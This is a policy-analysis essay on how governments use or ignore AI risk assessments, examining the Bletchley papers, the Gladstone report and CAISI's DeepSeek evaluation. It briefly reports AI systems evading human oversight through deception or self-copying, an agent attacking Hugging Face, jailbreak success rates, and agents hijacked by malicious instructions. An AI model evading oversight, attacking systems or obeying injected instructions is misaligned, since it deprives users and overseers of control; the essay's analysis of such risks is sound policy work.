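Only misuse got through every stage, but the regulation plan kept all three groups and barely changed their names. This is the best evidence that the discussion paper gave officials a way to organise the subject. The International AI Safety Report later used a similar division into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

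Governments also made some of the categories more precise. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers described severe risks that included help with chemical or biological weapons and AI systems that escape oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. But in February 2025, governments at the Paris summit issued a statement that was mainly about inclusion, jobs and the environment and did not mention loss of control. Britain declined to sign, partly because it thought the text neglected national security. France was the host, and its priorities had more effect on the text than the language governments had agreed at Bletchley and Seoul.

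A risk category can also disappear from ministers' announcements while work on it continues. AISI's 2025 remit did not name loss of control, yet that July the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control.

It is harder to show that officials got these ideas from the October papers. In September 2023, a month before the papers came out, the UK government announced that the summit would focus on misuse and loss of control. So the government, which sponsored the papers, had chosen the main categories before the papers explained them.

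Biden's executive order came out within days of the papers and listed very similar dangers, but part of it has a more likely source. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023 by a group of researchers that included some at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, lists the danger of a model "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The order refers to "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Two groups are unlikely to have come up with that phrase separately, so either the order's drafters took it from the researchers or both took it from somebody else. No government had to commission an assessment for the idea to reach the order, and some of the people who supplied it worked for the companies the order covered.

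### What would disprove a claim of influence

The UK case illustrates the main objection to conceptual use. A defender of the October papers can count every later mention of misuse as influence, and explain any omission by saying that the idea is still spreading. If no evidence could count against the claim that the papers had influence, we can't use it to judge whether they were worth writing.

The remedy is to state the claim precisely before looking at the evidence: which idea, which officials, and by what date. Several findings would then count against it:

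- Drafts from before the assessment already contain the idea.
- Similar officials who never received the assessment adopted the idea just as quickly.
- Officials use the new words but sort new cases exactly as they did before.
- The idea vanishes from internal papers as soon as the sponsor leaves.

The claim that the October papers introduced governments to misuse and loss of control fails the first test because of the September announcement, and the American order is evidence against it on the second. A narrower claim, that the papers' three groups shaped the 2024 regulation plan, still stands, though a draft of the plan from summer 2023 with the same three headings would refute it.

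Searching later documents for an idea from a report is a better test of the report's influence when the idea is distinctive. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that a report changed a ministry's thinking, and searches the ministry's later briefings for an unusual category from the report. The category has a 60% chance of appearing if the report changed the ministry's thinking and a 5% chance if it didn't. Finding it raises the investigator's estimate from 30% to 84%, and failing to find it lowers the estimate to 15%. Searching for a common word like "cybersecurity", which would appear either way, leaves the estimate at 30%.

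A government could also run an experiment by briefing a random half of its new policy staff on an assessment, then asking everyone six months later to rank a set of AI incidents and explain the ranking. If the two halves gave the same answers, the briefing had no lasting effect on how staff judged such incidents. The experiment would cost little compared with the assessment itself, although staff who discussed the briefing with colleagues would make the difference between the halves smaller.

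The survey provides a rough baseline for measuring the effect of PCAST's report. It closed on 15 July 2026, six days before OpenAI disclosed that its agent had attacked Hugging Face. If the same people answer again in late 2027 and more of them rank loss of control among the top threats, the council's supporters may credit the report with some of the change. To justify that claim, they would need to show that people who read the report changed their minds more than people who had only followed the news.

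## When assessments are used for justification or delay, or ignored

Officials can also use an assessment symbolically, without learning anything from it, and other assessments have no visible effect. These cases are easy to confuse because the policy stays the same in all of them.

### Four forms of symbolic use

In the hypothetical water case, one minister quoted the test to justify an earlier decision to merge two cyber agencies, and another delayed a decision by waiting for a second round of tests. Officials can also use an assessment to show that their organisation is competent. A department that newspapers accuse of not understanding AI might hold a launch event for the water test and print 2,000 copies of the results, even if none of its policy staff read them. Officials may also cite an assessment selectively, for example by telling parliament that most of the break-in attempts failed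 without mentioning that four in ten succeeded.

American policy on acid rain is a well-known case of officials using research to delay regulation. In 1980 Congress set up a ten-year research programme on the causes and effects of acid rain. For much of the decade, President Reagan's administration argued that the country needed more research before it made power stations cut their emissions. In November 1990, before the programme had published its final assessment, Congress required large cuts. Congress hadn't created the programme to cause delay, so the reason for commissioning an assessment doesn't determine how later officials will use it.

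Waiting for evidence is reasonable if some possible result would change the decision. One way to check is to ask the minister in advance what they would do after each possible result. If the minister would oppose a new law whatever the second round of tests found, the tests are not the reason for the delay.

### Looking competent and winning arguments

Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, describes two reasons an organisation might value research apart from improving its own work. Research has a *legitimising* function when it makes the organisation look competent, which helps it keep its budget and responsibilities. It has a *substantiating* function when it lends authority to a policy that others oppose. The department with the launch event is legitimising itself, and almost any serious-looking report would do. The minister defending the merger is substantiating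 a policy, so the findings have to support the merger.

Supporting an earlier decision and citing selectively are both substantiating uses. Buying time is harder to classify, because both supporters and opponents of a proposal can do it. When governments reject one of its proposals, the European Commission sometimes puts the proposal on hold and keeps gathering evidence on the subject, so that the governments gradually get used to the idea.

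Boswell expects all three uses of research, including the instrumental one, to be more common when an organisation feels insecure. The other conditions differ.

| Why the organisation uses research | Type of organisation | Type of policy |
|---|---|---|
| To improve its work | Its reputation depends on results, and it knows it lacks information | Any |
| To look competent | Its reputation depends on what it says and decides | People involved in the policy accept that the facts are uncertain |
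| To support its position | Any | People disagree, but they accept evidence as a way to settle the argument |

AI safety seems to fit the second row well. A road safety agency can count deaths, but a department trying to prevent a rare AI catastrophe has no comparable number, so it has more reason to point to its research. The third row implies that research will become less useful for winning arguments if voters' opinions, rather than evidence, come to settle AI policy. Both points apply the theory to a subject it wasn't written for.

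The theory's main example is the European Migration Network, which the Commission's justice directorate set up in 2002 after a summit of EU leaders called for it. The network's official purpose was to supply research to improve EU policy, but its remit was very broad, and the Commission at first wanted independent, well-known researchers to run it. Its first study covered the overall impact of immigration on European societies, and the summary was so controversial that the Commission cancelled the launch. A later study, on asylum reception, came out after the relevant directive had taken effect.

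Few of the directorate's staff knew about the studies unless they helped run the network. One official said of the network that "no-one's really mentioned it". Meanwhile, the Commission sent glossy brochures to members of the European Parliament, national governments and campaign groups. It was especially keen to publicise the network before negotiations over its legal basis.

A badly managed research programme could also produce late studies that nobody reads. The brochures are better evidence of a legitimising function, because they went to people who could affect the network's future. The evidence is thin, though, consisting of nine interviews, ten questionnaires, three observed meetings and some documents. Boswell also chose the case because it was likely to show symbolic use. The case shows that the two functions exist, but not how common they are.

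Officials in the same directorate also wanted different things from the network. Those who ran it stressed its value to policymakers, while senior managers cared more about whether it could make governments more willing to accept common policies. Looking for a single motive behind a government's AI assessment would therefore be a mistake.

### Telling symbolic use from non-use

Motives are hard to observe, but some of their consequences are not. The table combines Boswell's indicators with some simpler checks.

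| Question | Instrumental use | Symbolic use | Non-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did officials decide? | After the findings, and differently from their earlier plans | Before they commissioned the work, or they keep postponing the decision | They made no related decision |
| Which findings do they cite? | Welcome and unwelcome ones, or none in public | Mostly welcome ones | None |
| Who has to respond? | A named official, with a date | Perhaps only the press office | Nobody |
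| How much does the sponsor publicise the work? | It may not bother | A lot, or only to people it wants to persuade | Very little |

None of these signs is conclusive on its own. Officials who act on a secret briefing may appear to have ignored it, and a minister may sincerely cite a report that happens to support an existing policy.

Selective citation is the easiest sign to check. Suppose a report has ten equally important findings, five of which suit the minister. If the minister cites only two and both are welcome, that is weak evidence of selection, because two findings picked at random would both be welcome 22% of the time. With four findings, the chance falls to 2.4%. Real findings are not equally important, and a speech about hospitals will leave out the chapter on power stations, so a fair check covers several speeches.

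It also helps to ask, before the findings are known, who has to respond to them. Observers could already ask the White House this about the PCAST report.

### What happened to the Gladstone report

The State Department commissioned a report from Gladstone AI that could inform a decision on whether to add AI to the risks one of its bureaus monitored. Two of the company's founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, had briefed American officials on AI since 2021. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, officials often agreed that the risks were serious but said they were another team's job. Eventually the brothers found the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which dealt with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In October 2022 the bureau asked for bids to write the report.

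Gladstone, which had four staff, won the $250,000 contract. Its team spoke to more than 200 people in government, AI companies and research, and delivered a 247-page report on 26 February 2024. The report's summary, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), went far beyond the bureau's question, calling for a new regulator with the power to license AI systems, an international AI agency, and criminal and civil liability for damage that AI causes. TIME adds that the team wanted Congress to ban training AI systems above a certain level of computing power, and the authorities to consider outlawing the release of powerful open-weight models.

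The State Department could do little about most of this. Only Congress could create the regulator or ban training runs. The department was responsible for international agreements, but the plan put them last, after the United States had its own rules.

The report's first page has a disclaimer, common on contractors' reports, that its views are not those of the department or the US government. But *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, a CNN story by Egan, reports that a department official stressed the same point after publication. A White House spokesperson responded by praising President Biden's executive order on AI, which was already more than four months old.

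The table sets the main proposals against what came before and after them.

| Proposal | Before the report | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI observatory in government | The Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 | The institute continues as CAISSI, with a different remit |
| A task force across agencies | Biden's 2023 order created a White House AI council | President Trump revoked the order, then set up his own task force in 2026 |
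| A regulator that licenses AI models | Two senators proposed a licensing body in September 2023 | Three bills would create a regulator, but none is law |
| A legal limit on computing power for training | An open letter in March 2023 called for a pause on training the largest models | No limit |
| Restrictions on open-weight models | Researchers were already debating them | The Commerce Department advised against them in July 2024, and the White House promotes open models |
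| Tighter controls on AI chips | The government restricted exports to China in October 2022 | The government has tightened some controls and loosened others |
| Legal liability for damage | The same two senators proposed it | One of the three bills includes it |
| An international AI agency | The UN secretary-general had backed the idea | No such agency exists |

Most of the proposals, or something close to them, were circulating before Gladstone's report came out (see the middle column), so it is hard to credit Gladstone with much influence. The government took the opposite approach on open models. JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* reports that the Trump administration permitted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which some Republicans in Congress opposed.

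Licensing is the most likely case of slow influence. In June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary system for the government to examine new models before release. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls this a notable turn from his earlier hands-off approach. Later that month OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited for approval before the full launch. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the system is voluntary "in name only".

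That is fairly close to what Gladstone wanted, but the think tank traces it to Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. In 2024 Greg Allen, a policy expert, had told TIME that the government was unlikely to go as far as banning large training runs without "some kind of exogenous shock". Mythos was arguably such a shock, but it did not lead to a ban. The SAFE AI Act would come closer to one. Hashim and colleagues say the draft would let officials limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow or what goes into developing its models.

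No public evidence connects these bills to the report. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the first version of another of the three bills as part of a wider framework, the Great American AI Act. The Hart-Rudman commission's proposal also lay unused until a crisis, but in that case a congressional aide confirmed the connection. Anyone who suspects a similar connection here could search drafts of the bills for Gladstone's more unusual ideas. One is the "AI breakout timeline", the time somebody would need to train a system from scratch that equals the best existing one. The report's example regulatory regime aimed to keep that time at 18 months for a model like GPT-4.

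The report may have influenced people before it was finished. Jeremie Harris said in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that Gladstone held workshops where weapons experts from across the government criticised its analysis and recommendations. Some may have returned to their agencies with a different view of AI. This is plausible, but Harris has an interest in the workshops having mattered, and nobody seems to have asked the participants.

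The outcome of the original decision is also unclear, because the department did not answer when TIME asked whether the bureau had added AI to its list. In Senate testimony as the department's under secretary for arms control, DiNanno (2026) later described merging the bureau with the arms control bureau and creating a new Bureau of Emerging Threats. According to Computer Weekly, the new bureau covers the misuse of AI, so the department did eventually assign that responsibility. But it did so three years after the original request and under a different president, and the new bureau also handles cyberspace, outer space and quantum technology.

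As far as public evidence shows, the government did not use Gladstone's main proposals. The work may have gradually influenced officials' thinking, but this is unproven. There is little sign that the State Department used it symbolically. The department commissioned the work with a decision in mind, and afterwards kept its distance instead of seeking credit.

The department's lack of power over the proposals probably explains much of this, but doubts about the report may have contributed. VentureBeat reported that critics called the report's interviews unscientific, and that one of its three authors had left Gladstone and launched a political campaign group for AI safety on the day of publication. Jeremie Harris said the company had no part in the timing, but the coincidence made the report easier to dismiss as advocacy.

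The White House's 2025 AI plan did much better. Most of its 103 recommendations had seen progress within a year, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). But the White House was telling its own agencies to do what it already wanted, so the comparison mainly shows how much easier it is to get action when whoever writes a plan is also in charge of carrying it out.

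### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

One of the plan's instructions was to test Chinese AI models. On 30 September 2025, the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre compared them with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private.

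In the tests, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best model. When testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. In simulations, AI agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

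Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates" and showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". That goes further than the evidence, because the centre tested three models from one Chinese company and its results don't apply to French or Canadian models. Lutnick's statement also left out an awkward finding in the same announcement, that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

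Lutnick used the evaluation symbolically, to support the administration's existing commitment to American leadership in AI. Boswell calls this substantiating use. NIST's announcement mentions no decision that depended on the result, and it is hard to imagine a result that would have changed the policy. If DeepSeek had won, the administration would probably have argued that America needed to move faster.

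That does not make the evaluation symbolic, and findings that suit their sponsor can still be correct. If a bank planned to build a customer service agent on DeepSeek's model but chose another model after reading about the hijacked agents, it would be making instrumental use of the same tests. Senator Ted Budd claimed that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had this kind of benefit.

It is harder to tell whether the centre would have published a result that embarrassed the administration. Its later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 is some evidence that it would. NIST's results show the Chinese model level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test, at 96%, and ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on two. But the results as a whole were still unlikely to embarrass Washington, since V4 scored 44% on the centre's own software engineering test and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Publishing a finding that an American model was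 less safe than a Chinese one would have been stronger evidence of the centre's independence, but outsiders have had less chance of seeing such a finding since the centre's public reports were halted.

### Whether symbolic use can do some good

Symbolic use of an assessment can still be useful, because an official who cites evidence in public, even for show, gives critics a standard to apply later. Commerce Secretary Lutnick treated DeepSeek's weak safeguards as a reason not to rely on it. If an American model later answered 60% of malicious requests under the same test, a member of Congress could ask why the Commerce Department considered that acceptable.

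An organisation that starts research for appearances can also end up with something useful. By 2006 the European Migration Network was choosing narrower topics and timing some studies to come out before the Commission's proposals. Most policy staff still ignored the studies, but the network had people and procedures that could produce a relevant one when somebody wanted it.

Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 may be the best example of a commitment that lasted. He could have used the panel he asked for just to delay, but his veto message had committed him to acting later, and he was still in office when the panel reported.

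Other commitments have been much weaker. Trump's June 2026 order stated that it did not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing" of new AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to remove two Anthropic models from public access. In August the Center for American Progress quoted the order to criticise the administration, but in December Hashim and colleagues still described approval before release as the administration's current approach. The next president revoked the order that Biden's spokesperson had cited in reply to Gladstone.

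Critics can use a commitment most effectively when it is specific and the person who made it is still accountable for it. If a minister says only that the government is "waiting for the evidence", critics have very little to hold the minister to.
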